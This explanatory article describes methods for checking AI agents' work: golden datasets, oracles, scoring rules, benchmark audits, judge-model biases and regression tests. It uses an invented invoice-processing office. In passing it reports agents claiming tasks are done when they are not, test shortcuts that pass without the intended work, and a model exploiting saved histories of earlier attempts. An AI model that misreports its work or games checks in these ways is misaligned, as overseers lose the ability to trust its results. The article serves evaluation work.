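# Verifying AI agent outputs with golden datasets, property tests, differential testing and sampled human checks

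## What it takes to check an agent's output

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps using a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. It calls tools such as a database or a web browser and uses the results to choose its next step. Agents now write software, process documents and handle customers' requests, and someone has to decide whether to accept their work. The methods for checking it come mostly from software testing, and the rest come from statistics. Software testers have recognized since the 1970s that it can be hard to tell whether a program's output is correct.

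An agent leaves up to three things behind: an artefact (such as code, a record or a report), a changed state in another system (such as a new database entry or a completed payment) and a record of the steps it took. These may not match, so an agent's own statement that it has finished is weak evidence that it has done the task. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls the record of steps the transcript and the final state the outcome. In its example, a flight-booking agent's transcript ends by saying that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reports on 1,750 runs covering 50 tasks and four models. One of the models submitted work in every trial, and an external check accepted 44% of it.

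People can rarely read all of an agent's output any more. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told them to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. A pull request is a proposed code change, which colleagues normally review before it is merged. By April 2026 the company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but the pool of reviewers was only 1.5 times as large, so the load on each reviewer had roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to about 21%. Over the same period, the share reviewed by automated tools rose from about 19% to about 84%.

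Developers reversed merged changes no more often than before, which counts against a sudden collapse in quality. But He and colleagues acknowledge that reversals are a coarse signal, because they miss unnoticed defects and code that will be hard to maintain. The company also put no limit on spending for AI tools, so its reviewers probably felt more pressure than most. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives a general reason to expect the same pressure elsewhere. In its model, the cost of producing work with AI falls faster than the cost of verifying it, because verification still needs time from scarce experts. The paper predicts that firms will then put unverified work into use instead of slowing down.

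### An invented accounts office

The example used throughout is invented, including its figures. An accounts office receives 10,000 supplier invoices a month. An agent opens each one and enters a record of its supplier, dates, line items, tax and total in the accounting system. The record is the artefact, and the changed state is the ledger, which the office later uses to make payments.

The same office shares some bills, such as electricity, among several departments. A coding agent wrote a small function that takes an amount and each department's percentage and returns what each department owes. Splitting €100.00 equally among three departments and rounding to the cent gives shares that total €99.99, so the function must also assign the missing cent to a department.

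The function and the invoice agent fail in different ways. The function's code doesn't change between runs, so it always splits the same bill the same way, and a fault recurs whenever a bill that triggers it arrives. The invoice agent starts afresh on every document, so it may misread an invoice today that it read correctly yesterday.

### Is this output right, and will the next thousand be?

Before the office pays a €40,000 invoice, it needs to know whether the agent's record of that invoice is right, so a person or a program has to check that record. Before it lets the agent work unattended next month, the office needs to estimate how many of the agent's records will be right. That estimate requires results from many records similar to the ones the agent will handle, plus a margin of error for chance.

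An overall accuracy rate and a check of a single output can't replace each other. An agent that processes 10,000 invoices a month and gets 99% of them right still enters about 100 wrong records, and the accuracy rate doesn't show which ones are wrong. Carefully checking the €40,000 invoice protects that payment, but the office learns almost nothing about the other 9,999.

The same distinction applies to benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions used to test AI models. *New Report*, a February 2026 notice from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on exactly those questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. People often report one number without deciding which of the two they mean.

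An agent's average accuracy can also hide how it fails. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of consistency for agents that attempt the same tasks several times. The measure is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. An agent that always succeeds on half of its tasks and always fails on the other half scores 1, while an agent that succeeds half the time on every task scores 0, though both have an accuracy of 50%. The office could use the first agent by sending the kinds of invoice it gets wrong to a clerk, but it wouldn't know which invoices to send if it used the second. Rabanser and colleagues applied twelve measures, including this one, to 15 models and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

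### The oracle problem

Any check needs an input and an oracle, which is software testers' term for whatever determines whether the output is acceptable. An oracle may be a stored answer, a rule, another program or a person. In *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, Mughal and Bilal (2026) divide a test into an input, the program, its output and the oracle, and say that the oracle is the hard part to set up.

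For many tasks, nobody has the correct answer beforehand, which is known as the oracle problem. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, the standard survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term "test oracle" to a 1978 paper by William Howden. It defines an oracle as a partial function D that takes what a tester did to a system and how the system responded, and returns true (accept) or false (reject). The function is partial because it returns no verdict for some behaviour. The survey contrasts D with the ground truth G, an imaginary oracle that is always right. Nobody can know G outside trivial cases, but it gives a standard for measuring real oracles.

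The problem takes several forms in the accounts office. A clerk can produce a correct record of each invoice, but only by reading the document and typing in the fields, which is the work the agent was meant to save. For the bill-splitting function, nobody will ever work out the right shares for every possible bill. Other outputs have no single right answer. If an agent reports on whether a supplier is likely to go bankrupt, two good analysts may disagree about what the report should conclude. The same problem arises in software. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) notes that one engineer's oracle may differ from another's, so the usual assumption of a single true oracle is unreasonable.

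Testers can reject some wrong outputs without knowing the right answer. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, an essay by a teacher of the subject, recounts Elaine Weyuker's 1980 argument that a full oracle seldom exists in practice and that testers rely on partial ones. For example, you can reject 7,000,000 as the product of 1.465732 and 2.74312 without working it out. The testing site DevelopSense gives the example of the cosine function, whose values all lie between −1 and 1, so an output of 4.2 must be wrong. Similarly, a program can reject an invoice record whose tax exceeds its total without opening the invoice. Passing such a check doesn't show that the record is correct, because a believable tax figure may still be wrong.

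### False alarms, missed errors, coverage and confidence intervals

A check can mistakenly accept a wrong output (a missed error) or reject a correct one (a false alarm). *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* illustrates both with cases from the tester Doug Hoffman. A program that takes ten hours to add 2 and 2 and return 4 passes a test that looks only at the answer, though something is plainly broken. A printer that doesn't print a test page within the expected minute fails its test, though it may have been busy with another computer's long document. Hoffman thought testers could not rule out either mistake, because nobody can write down everything about a system's state before and after a test.

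Barr and colleagues define two properties of an oracle, where D(a) means that the oracle accepts a and G(a) means that a is correct. An oracle is sound if D(a) ⇒ G(a), so it misses no errors. It is complete if G(a) ⇒ D(a), so it raises no false alarms. In general, an oracle cannot be both sound and complete.

When errors are rare, false alarms can outnumber real ones even if a check seldom flags a correct record. Suppose 200 of the office's 10,000 records for the month are wrong, and a check catches 90% of the wrong ones but also flags 3% of the correct ones. It catches 180 errors, misses 20, and rejects 294 good records, so about six in ten of its alarms are false. Strict checks may still seem sensible, because a missed error means a wrong payment and a false alarm takes only a few minutes of a clerk's time, but a clerk who keeps finding nothing wrong may stop looking hard.

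Input coverage is how much of the variety an agent will meet in use has been tried in the checks. Five hundred one-page domestic invoices make a large test set with poor coverage if the office also receives credit notes, foreign currencies and twelve-page telephone bills. (Programmers also use "coverage" for something different, the share of a program's code that a test runs.) A computer can generate thousands of inputs, but this does not supply an oracle to judge the outputs. Kim (2026) makes this point in *Happiness U-Curve*, a keynote to a programming-languages conference, using a project on an authorization system. A better generator of well-formed inputs raised coverage by 4% and found 28% more problems before release than a hand-coded generator, but the team still had to write about 80 checks by hand to judge the outputs.

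The last term, confidence interval, concerns the forecast for the next thousand outputs. An error rate estimated from a sample can be too high or too low by chance, and a confidence interval is a range around the estimate that allows for this. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that, over many repeated samples, would produce a range containing the true rate about 95% of the time.

In one real case, Mughal and Bilal used an AI model to sort the literature for their own review. The model discarded 2,067 of 2,245 papers as irrelevant. The two researchers re-read a sample of 207 of the discards and found one that the model should have kept, an error rate of 0.48% (95% interval: 0.01% to 2.66%). At that rate, the model would have wrongly discarded about nine of the 1,860 papers they did not re-read, though the interval allows for anything from none to 50.

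How wide the interval should be depends on what the estimate is for. According to NIST, intervals for generalized accuracy are wider than those for accuracy on a fixed benchmark because they also account for the choice of questions. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the benchmark without enough evidence that they differ across the wider population of questions. Similarly, if an office tests two agents on one set of old invoices, a clear difference in their results may not be enough to tell which will do better next month.

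### Where each method gets its oracle

Mughal and Bilal classify oracles by their source of authority, meaning what the checker can point to when somebody disputes a verdict. They applied this classification to 83 studies in which a language model writes the oracle or acts as one. In 35, the authority was a written description of what the program should do. In 17, it was the existing code or its existing tests. These are a weak basis for finding faults, because an oracle that treats current behaviour as correct detects later changes but passes any error already present. The four methods of checking an agent's output also differ in their source of authority.

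In a golden dataset, the oracle is a set of answers that people agreed on beforehand. The office might keep several hundred past invoices, each with a record its bookkeepers have reviewed and agreed on, and compare the agent's records with those. The comparison depends on how careful the bookkeepers were, and it covers only the invoices in the set.

Property tests and invariants check an output against a rule that every correct output must obey. When a bill is split among departments, for example, the shares must add up to the total, so a program can try thousands of bills without anyone working out the correct shares. However, some wrong outputs also satisfy the rule. An output that wrongly charges the whole bill to one department would pass, because the sum is still correct.

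In differential testing, the oracle is a second program or an earlier version of the same one. The office gives two bill-splitting functions the same bills and examines every bill on which they differ. Agreement is weaker evidence of correctness when the functions are less independent. Mughal and Bilal treat several programs from the same language model as the weakest case, since one misunderstanding can affect all of them.

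Sampled human checks rely on a reviewer's judgement at the time of review. Human review is slow and expensive, but it is the remaining option when no stored answer, rule or second program will do, and reviewers can apply expectations that nobody has written down. If the sample is chosen by a fair rule, their findings also give an estimate of the error rate for the whole month's invoices.

Mughal and Bilal class using another language model to judge the output as a mechanism, a way of computing the verdict, so it does not add a fifth source. The verdict can rest on different authorities. A model that compares each invoice record with the office's written entry rules bases its verdict on those rules. If the same model calls a record correct without consulting any rules, its verdict rests on whatever it learned in training, and a bookkeeper who disagrees has nothing to inspect.

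## Building a golden dataset and scoring against it

A case is one input in a golden dataset, together with its reference answer or agreed condition for passing. In the accounts office, a case is a past invoice and its agreed record, and the calculations below assume the office collects 500 cases.

### Choosing the cases

Invented invoices tend to be tidier than real ones, so the office should draw its cases from its own files, including invoices that have already caused problems. Anthropic advises teams to begin with 20 to 50 simple tasks based on real failures, which they can find in bug reports and support requests. A set this small is enough at first because early changes to an agent usually have large effects, but a mature agent needs more and harder cases.

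Some products make it very easy to collect test cases. Google Cloud's *Evaluation*, the manual for the test feature of an agent-building tool, explains how to save a past conversation as a "golden" test case. But the agent may have made mistakes in that conversation, so someone has to check it before it can serve as a reference for correct behavior.

A random draw contains few rare cases. If one invoice in 200 is a credit note, 500 random invoices will include about two or three. The office should therefore add more of the rare types that are costly to get wrong, such as credit notes, invoices in foreign currencies and invoices for very large amounts. These additions distort the overall score. Suppose credit notes make up 10% of the set but 0.5% of the monthly work, and the agent gets 98% of other invoices and 70% of credit notes right. It scores 95.2% on the set, but would get about 97.9%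 of a normal month's records right. The office can report a separate score for each type, or weight the scores by each type's share of the real work.

The set also needs inputs on which the agent should do nothing. When Anthropic tested web search in its chatbot, it included questions that need a search, such as the weather, and questions that don't, such as who founded Apple. Testing only the first kind can produce an agent that searches for almost everything. The office's set should likewise include duplicate invoices and account statements, which the agent should leave out of the ledger.

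### Writing the references

A bookkeeper should write each reference from the invoice without seeing the agent's record, because people easily approve a plausible figure that is already filled in. A second bookkeeper should then do the same without seeing the first one's work. Anthropic's standard for a good task is that two experts would independently reach the same verdict on an answer.

When the two records differ, one bookkeeper may have mistyped a number, or there may be a rule that nobody wrote down, such as whether "date" means the date on the invoice or the date it arrived. The office should settle the rule and include it in the agent's instructions. Otherwise, the agent will fail cases because its instructions were incomplete. Anthropic gives an example from METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities. Several of METR's tasks told agents to reach a stated score, but the grading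 required them to exceed it, so models that followed the instructions did worse than models that ignored them.

Sometimes experts can't agree on an answer. In *ELT-Bench-Verified*, Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues (2026) audited a benchmark for agents that prepare business data and found 30 columns of reference data that no reasonable reading of the task could produce. Three data engineers independently wrote database queries to work out what the columns should contain. On average, two engineers agreed on 57.8% of the columns, and all three got different results on six columns. The auditors removed the 30 columns because any replacement would have been arbitrary.

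Computing reference answers with a program saves labour where it is possible. In *Trace Evolution Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents improve from records of their own work, the reference answers come from running queries on the published tables. But any fault in the program enters every reference it computes, and rerunning the program won't reveal it. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) audited nine public benchmarks that ask models to apply written rules to cases. In one, about which property a bankrupt person may keep, a program calculated that a rule could protect at most $4,450 of a car's value, but the final reference answer protected $8,200 under the same rule. Rerunning the program reproduced the published figures, including the inconsistent ones.

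Before a case enters the set, the office can run two inexpensive controls to confirm that the reference passes the case's check and that an agent that does nothing fails it. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applied both controls to AI-generated test environments. In 1,451 rounds of building, the controls rejected 349 candidates. A separate AI reviewer, which read the instructions and the checker, rejected another 638 that had passed the controls. Its most common finding was a shortcut that earned a pass without the intended work. The controls can't reveal such shortcuts because they test only the reference and an agent that does nothing.

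### Versions, held-out cases and retirement

References change as people find mistakes in them, so the office should number each version of the set and record which version produced each score. It should also save the agent's outputs. Xiao and Cai point out that the office can rescore old outputs after correcting a reference or the scoring, but needs new outputs after changing the input or the instructions.

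Part of the dataset should stay hidden from the agent and from whoever tunes it. *Trace Evolution Bench* divides each of its three collections into 80 cases for improving the agent, 20 for validation and 40 held-out cases that never change. Such a split can fail if near-copies of the held-out cases appear in the other groups. *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a dataset in which several questions come from the same recorded sequence of tool calls, and it keeps all of those questions in the same group. Invoices from one supplier share a layout, so if the office wants to know how the agent will handle new suppliers, it should hold out every invoice from some suppliers.

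Held-out cases can still have wrong reference answers. In one benchmark that Xiao and Cai audited, the task is to judge whether a record of an agent's actions breaks a policy. The held-out set contains 60 groups of identical inputs with conflicting reference answers. A system that always gives the same answer to the same input must disagree with at least 61 of those reference answers.

Cases also go stale when, for example, a tax rate changes or a supplier takes a new name, making the old reference wrong. The office should correct or retire these cases. Other cases become too easy. Once the agent passes nearly all of them, they can't show further improvement, but they remain useful for comparing a new version with the old one. Cases that no agent ever passes should be checked too. Anthropic says that they usually have a broken task or checker, but *ProbeAgent* suggests some caution about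 deleting them. Huang and colleagues reran the reference solutions in nine environments where every agent they tested had failed, and all nine solutions passed.

### Five ways to score an output

Once the references exist, a scoring rule determines how close an output must be to pass. Every rule rejects some correct work, as the accounts office would find with each of these:

| Scoring rule | What it checks for an invoice | A correct result that it would reject |
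|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Every field is identical to the reference, character by character | "1240.00" where the reference has "1,240.00" |
| Match after normalising | Fields agree once a program has put numbers, dates and capital letters into one form | The supplier's trading name where the reference has its registered name |
| Final state | The ledger contains one new entry with the right supplier and total | Two entries that correctly divide the invoice between departments |
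| List of assertions | The tax rate is valid, the due date is right and the agent looked up the supplier | A correct record made without a lookup because the invoice showed the supplier's number |
| Language model as judge | A model compares the agent's description of the purchase with the reference | A description with more detail than the reference |

Exact matching suits identifiers such as invoice numbers, where one wrong character matters. For other outputs, it tests formatting as much as content. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on CORE-Bench, partly because the grading rejected "96.12" where the reference was "96.124991…". It scored 95% after fixes to the grading and tasks, and with a less restrictive program around the model.

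Normalising removes many of these false alarms. In ELT-Bench, the benchmark that Zanoli and colleagues audited, one column was "the GNP growth rate of the country". The agent gave decimals such as 0.0441 and the reference had percentages such as 4.41, so all 178 values failed. The auditors changed the scoring script to treat percentages and decimals as equivalent. They also made it ignore tiny rounding differences, differences in how true, false and missing values were written, and row order where the task didn't specify one. Each of these rules can also hide an error. If the office treats a blank tax field as zero, it can't tell an invoice with no tax from one whose tax the agent failed to read.

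A mistake in the normalising step can invalidate the whole score. LegalBench's tax questions ask for an amount, and the published scorer deleted the decimal point from each answer, so it read $259,487.13 as 25,948,713 and compared that with a reference of $259,487. Xiao and Cai kept the decimal point and also fixed a formula that rejected a correct answer of zero. Rescoring the same answers against the same references raised the number accepted from 8 or 9 out of 96 to between 87 and 91 for each of the three models they tested. The scorer also allows an error of about 10%, so it would accept a record of €43,900 for the office's €40,000 invoice.

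A check of the final state doesn't depend on what the agent claims or how it got there, but it can still reject a good result that nobody anticipated. In a simulated airline test, Opus 4.5 failed a case because it found a loophole in the booking policy that gave the customer a better solution than the expected one. The check may also be too loose. Xiao and Cai describe a scheduling task that allowed at most one hour between consecutive requests, while its checker allowed 24 hours. Another checker counted password records without confirming that they belonged to different users, so it would pass one valid record repeated several times.

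With a list of assertions, the office can see which part of a task failed and give partial credit. But anything missing from the list goes unchecked. In one task from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of simulated office work, the agent has to tell each manager what some equipment costs and whether the budget covers it. When Xiao and Cai submitted replies with the right totals but a missing or reversed budget decision, the checker gave the replies full credit. Assertions about the agent's steps can instead reject good results. In Google Cloud's tool, an unexpected tool call fails a golden test, even if the conversation ends well. Anthropic found that checking for a fixed sequence of steps made tests too brittle, and recommends grading what the agent produced.

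Free text usually needs a person or a language model to judge it. Google Cloud's tool rates how well a reply's meaning matches the expected one, from 0 for contradictory to 4 for fully consistent. Model judges can wrongly reject answers that contain more detail than a short reference answer. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal questions in Korean, a model judge agreed with human evaluators 88.30% of the time. In most of the disagreements, the judge rejected a correct answer, typically because it was more specific than a concise official answer. The judge also accepted some vague answers that the human evaluators marked down for leaving out a necessary name.

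A judge may also disregard the reference when it conflicts with what the model learned in training. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced the references in four sets of questions with wrong ones. For each question they wrote one answer that matched the original reference and one that matched the replacement, and told 13 judge models to grade both against whichever reference was supplied. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, about the same as guessing, mainly because it rejected answers that matched the new reference. The drop almost disappeared when the replacement was an answer the judge itself believed.

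Lee and colleagues conclude that neither larger models nor instructions to follow the reference solve the problem. Their results are more encouraging for models that reason before they answer. On the same science questions, GPT-5 fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. The ordinary version of Qwen-3-30B fell from 98.6% to 49.3%, and its reasoning version from 99.0% to 85.2%. The office should still test its own judge on cases where the right answer has recently changed, such as a new tax rate, and compare the judge's verdicts with human ratings before relying on them.

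Whichever rule it uses, the office must decide how to count cases for which the agent returned nothing. The official scorer for ConditionalQA, a set of questions about policy documents, left such cases out of the average. The model Gemma 4 31B gave no valid output for 53 of 285 questions and scored 58.02% with that scorer, but 47.23% when Xiao and Cai counted the missing outputs as failures. An invoice that the agent skips goes unpaid, so it should count as a failure too.

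### The arithmetic of wrong references

Suppose a share e of the references is wrong and the agent errs on a share a of the cases. Suppose also that the two kinds of error are independent, and that a wrong answer never matches a wrong reference. The agent then passes a case only if its answer and the reference are both right, so

measured score = (1 − a)(1 − e).

If 5% of references are wrong, a perfect agent would score 95%, and an agent that errs on 4% of cases would score 0.96 × 0.95 = 91.2%. The office would think the second agent's error rate was 8.8%, more than twice the true rate.

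This produces 44 failures in the office's 500 cases. In 24 of them only the reference was wrong, in 19 only the agent was wrong, and in one both were. More than half of the failures are therefore false alarms, and a developer who tunes the agent to remove them will teach it to repeat the bookkeepers' mistakes.

If the office knows e, it can recover the true accuracy by dividing the score by 1 − e. Under these assumptions, wrong references lower every agent's score by the same proportion, so they don't change which agent scores highest on average.

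Real errors are less evenly spread than the formula assumes. In RuleArena Tax, a benchmark that Xiao and Cai audited, the reference program omitted an instruction to enter zero whenever a certain subtraction gave a negative result. Correcting this changed 27 of 300 reference answers, or 9%. On the corrected references, Claude Haiku 5.5 had 224 answers accepted and Gemma 4 31B had 220. The formula predicts that the faulty references would reduce these to about 204 and 200, leaving the gap at four. The actual figures were 209 and 195, a gap of 14. Gemma had correctly answered 25 of the 27 affected cases and Haiku only 16, so the faulty references lowered Gemma's score more.

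Wrong answers can also match wrong references, which may make the score too high. One of Haiku's answers passed under the old tax references because other mistakes in its calculation happened to produce the same wrong total. Systematic matches are a greater danger. If the office drafts its references with the agent and the bookkeepers only skim them, the references will contain the agent's errors, and the agent will pass those cases every time.

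### What the audits of 2026 found

In ELT-Bench, an agent collects data from several sources, loads it into a warehouse and transforms it into tables. A script then compares each column with a reference. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 loaded the data successfully in 96 of 100 tasks, but only 46 of the 203 tables (22.66%) passed. Zanoli and colleagues started from this score, which looked too low.

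The audit covered 660 mismatched columns in the 81 tasks where the agent produced tables but failed the comparison. For each column, another model, Claude Opus 4.5, looked for a query that would reproduce the reference, and a data engineer reviewed every diagnosis. The agent was at fault in 442 columns (67.0%) and the benchmark in 218 (33.0%). Because each task has many columns, 67 of the 81 tasks (82.7%) contained at least one benchmark fault.

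Most of the problems came from the scoring script, which had rejected equivalent answers in 156 columns. Ambiguous descriptions affected 32 columns, and 30 had wrong references. Fixing only the script raised the number of passing tables from 46 to 61, and removing only the columns with wrong references raised it to 50. Doing both raised it to 66 (32.51%). The auditors kept the ambiguous descriptions because they thought agents should be able to handle unclear requests.

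Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, looked for faults without waiting for an agent to fail. Their tool, BenchGuard, prompts a language model to find contradictions among a task's instructions, reference solution, scoring script and computing environment. They applied it to ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that nine subject experts had helped to review, and found 12 defects that the benchmark's creators then confirmed. In one, the instructions named a different data file from the one the reference solution used. In another, the instructions specified chemical structures, but the script checked for drug names.

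These 12 defects show that expert review had missed real faults, but they don't show how many BenchGuard missed. To measure that, Tu and colleagues used 50 biology tasks from another benchmark, where experts had independently made revisions that addressed 24 separate issues. Five models together identified 20 of the 24 (83.3%), and the best single model found 13. The whole audit cost less than $15, but someone had to sort through its 383 findings, which included duplicates from different models. The experts had not flagged that one reference solution silently dropped two samples, but all five models noticed it. Tu and colleagues suggest that people who write a solution tend to assume their own unstated choices are obvious.

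In this kind of audit, the office would give a model the entry rules, the invoice, the reference and the scoring script for each case. Bookkeepers would then review whatever the model flagged.

### Auditing only the disagreements

Checking the cases where an agent and the reference disagree is an efficient way to find wrong references. In the office's example, the 44 failures include all 25 wrong references, so the bookkeepers need to re-read 44 invoices instead of 500. Wrong references make up 57% of the failures but 5% of the whole set, so their share of the failures does not directly measure their share of the set.

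In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks and flagged 1,140 questions on which most models disagreed with the reference answer. An automated checker that could search for evidence examined 998 of them. It confirmed that 238 reference answers (23.8%) were wrong and found that 653 flags (65.4%) were false alarms. Berriche and colleagues state that the 23.8% measures how often a flag was right, not the benchmarks' error rate.

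Auditing only the disagreements may also miss many wrong references. Suppose the agent makes the same mistake as the bookkeepers on 10 of the 25 invoices with wrong references, and gets the other 15 right. It also makes errors on 10 other invoices, so its true accuracy is still 96%, but now only 25 cases fail. The audit finds 15 wrong references and misses the 10 among the 475 passes. After the office corrects the 15, the agent's score rises from 95% to 98%, which is further from its true accuracy than before.

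The ELT-Bench audit is one-sided in the same way. It looked for faults only among failed columns, so its corrections could raise the agent's score but not lower it. Three engineers also reviewed 15 columns that had passed and agreed with the script on all of them, but they judged whether the agent's values matched the reference, not whether the reference was right.

To estimate the overall error rate, the office also has to check some of the passes. It could re-read a random fifth of the 475, which is 95 invoices, and expect to find about two wrong references. Multiplying by five gives 10, and adding the 15 from the failures gives 25 out of 500. The number found in the sample would vary by chance.

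Huang and colleagues checked a random sample of 20 of *ProbeAgent*'s environments by hand and found one with a wrong expected value (5%). Six (30%) had either a wrong value or an ambiguity about the required format, such as a checker that required a particular spacing or order of fields not specified in the instructions. Because the sample was random, these percentages estimate rates for the whole collection, but a sample of 20 leaves them very uncertain. The 95% interval is about 0.1% to 25% for wrong values and about 12% to 54% for either problem.

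### New kinds of case and leaked answers

Even with perfect references, a golden set gives evidence only about the kinds of case it contains, so NIST's distinction between benchmark and generalized accuracy applies to it. Adding more cases of the same kinds doesn't provide evidence about other kinds. *Trace Evolution Bench* tests agents on new kinds directly. In two of its three collections, 12 of the 40 held-out cases are of kinds that never appear in the other parts. Even so, its documentation doesn't claim that it measures performance in real use.

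A score is also less useful if the model saw the answers in training or the agent finds them while it works. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an advantage by reading the saved history of earlier attempts, so each attempt should start from a clean environment. In July 2026 NIST launched a programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the programme is meant to give more objective results than public benchmarks.

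Private invoices are unlikely to be in a model's training data, but their answers can still leak into the agent's instructions through tuning. Each time a developer reads the failures, adjusts the instructions and reruns the same cases, the instructions fit those cases a little better. After many rounds, the agent may handle those 500 invoices well but new ones no better than before. The held-out cases can reveal this if the developer runs them rarely and doesn't tune on their failures. If the score on the visible cases keeps rising but the held-out score doesn't, the office should replace the visible cases with recent invoices.

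## Detecting regressions when results vary between runs

A golden dataset also lets the office compare one version of the agent with another. Switching to a newer model or rewording the agent's instructions can introduce errors that the old version didn't make. A fall in quality from an earlier version, the baseline, is a regression. Agents can give different results on the same invoice from run to run, so part of any difference between two versions' scores is chance, and the office can't reliably find regressions by running each version once.

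### Why one run per case misleads

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this variation on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems in which automated tests decide whether an agent's repair works. They tested three models, each with two sets of tools and at two settings, and ran the whole benchmark ten times for each combination, for a total of 60,000 runs. The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination, even though the agent had not changed. If a developer rewords an agent's instructions and its score drops by 3 points, chance alone may explain the drop.

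One of the problems was to add a method to a class in Django, a framework for building websites. In two runs, the same agent wrote the same first 93 tokens (words or parts of words), then continued with "Let me search" in the first run and "Let me check" in the second. In the first run it looked in a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. In the second it searched a whole directory and succeeded.

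Both runs used a temperature of zero, which makes the model always choose the most likely next token. The output can still vary, because small differences in how the computers round numbers and group requests can change a token. A lower temperature can also make the agent worse. With one set of tools, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the problems at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to get steadier scores. The office should test its agent with the settings it will use for real invoices.

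With the other set of tools, DeepSWE-preview solved an average of 34.4% of the problems per attempt. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that in five attempts it would solve 52.9% of the problems at least once, but only 15.5% all five times. On about 37% of the problems, then, it would pass some attempts and fail others, so the result of a single run depends partly on chance.

A team that tests an agent on a single task of its own can't average results across tasks. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) examines this situation using 584 runs of one task, in which an agent improves a program that predicts late flights. Six pairings of agent and model had 52 runs each. Results typically varied more between runs of the same pairing than between the six pairings' averages. When pairings were compared on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44%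 of the time. Ranking them reliably would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

Three runs were enough to improve the program itself. Rejecting any attempts that broke the rules and choosing the best of the rest reliably gave a better program than a single attempt did. But the best of several runs is a misleading measure of the version that produced it, and Jarmak warns against choosing which run to report after seeing the results.

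### Comparing two versions case by case

Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, describes a system for regression-testing agents and defines a regression as

p_new < p_base − δ,

where p_base and p_new are the two versions' probabilities of passing, and δ (delta) is the largest drop the tester will tolerate. The office should choose δ before it sees any results. A drop of 2 percentage points would mean 200 more wrong records a month, so suppose it sets δ at 2 points.

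Next, the office fixes the baseline by recording the model version, instructions, tools, settings, dataset version and scoring rule, so that it can run the old version again. Old scores alone may not be a fair comparison, because an outside company usually runs the model. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka fixed the agent versions and model names in their study, but note that the hosts could still change the software behind those names at any time. The office should therefore run both versions on the same cases in the same period, alternating between them.

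A regression check can also compare the baseline with itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses such a null test, comparing two samples from the same model. A procedure that often finds a difference between such samples will also raise false alarms about new versions.

Suppose the office runs each version once on the same 200 invoices, with these results:

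| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline right | 170 | 14 |
| Baseline wrong | 4 | 12 |

The baseline got 184 invoices right (92%) and the new version 174 (87%). On 182 invoices the two versions had the same result, which gives no information about which is better. The exact McNemar test uses only the 18 that changed. If the versions were equally good, each changed invoice would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The chance of four or fewer heads in 18 tosses is

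(1 + 18 + 153 + 816 + 3,060) / 2¹⁸ = 4,048 / 262,144 ≈ 0.0154.

Doubling this to include equally uneven results in the other direction gives p ≈ 0.031, so two equally good versions would produce a split at least this uneven about 3% of the time. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a software library that uses this exact calculation when fewer than 25 cases have changed and an approximation otherwise.

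If the same scores had come from two separate groups of 200 invoices, p would be about 0.10, because one group might have contained harder invoices. Testing both versions on the same invoices rules out that explanation.

The McNemar test checks whether there was any drop at all, while the office wants to know whether the drop exceeds 2 points. The observed drop is 5 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.9 to 9.1. Under a strict rule, the new version fails if the whole interval is above 2 points and passes if the whole interval is below 2. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, as it is here, even though p is below 0.05. The office can test more invoices and keep the old version running in the meantime.

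Bhardwaj's looser rule fails a version when p is below the chosen level and the observed drop is at least δ, so it would fail this one. It stops bad versions sooner, but it will also stop some whose true drop is smaller than δ. To pass, a version needs a p above the chosen level and a test large enough to have probably detected a drop of δ. The size requirement matters because small tests can miss large drops. If the office had tried only 40 invoices, with three going from right to wrong and one from wrong to right, the observed drop would again be 5 points, but p would be 0.625. Bhardwaj's release procedure sends inconclusive results to a person instead of blocking the release automatically.

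The last step is to read the invoices whose results changed. Some will have changed by chance. An agent that reads each of 40 difficult invoices correctly 80% of the time will give different results on about 13 of them in two runs of the same version. A bookkeeper can run the changed invoices several more times with both versions, see which errors recur, and look for a common cause, such as a new supplier layout. These extra runs help explain the original result but shouldn't replace it. If the office reruns only the new version's failures and counts any that now pass, the score can only rise.

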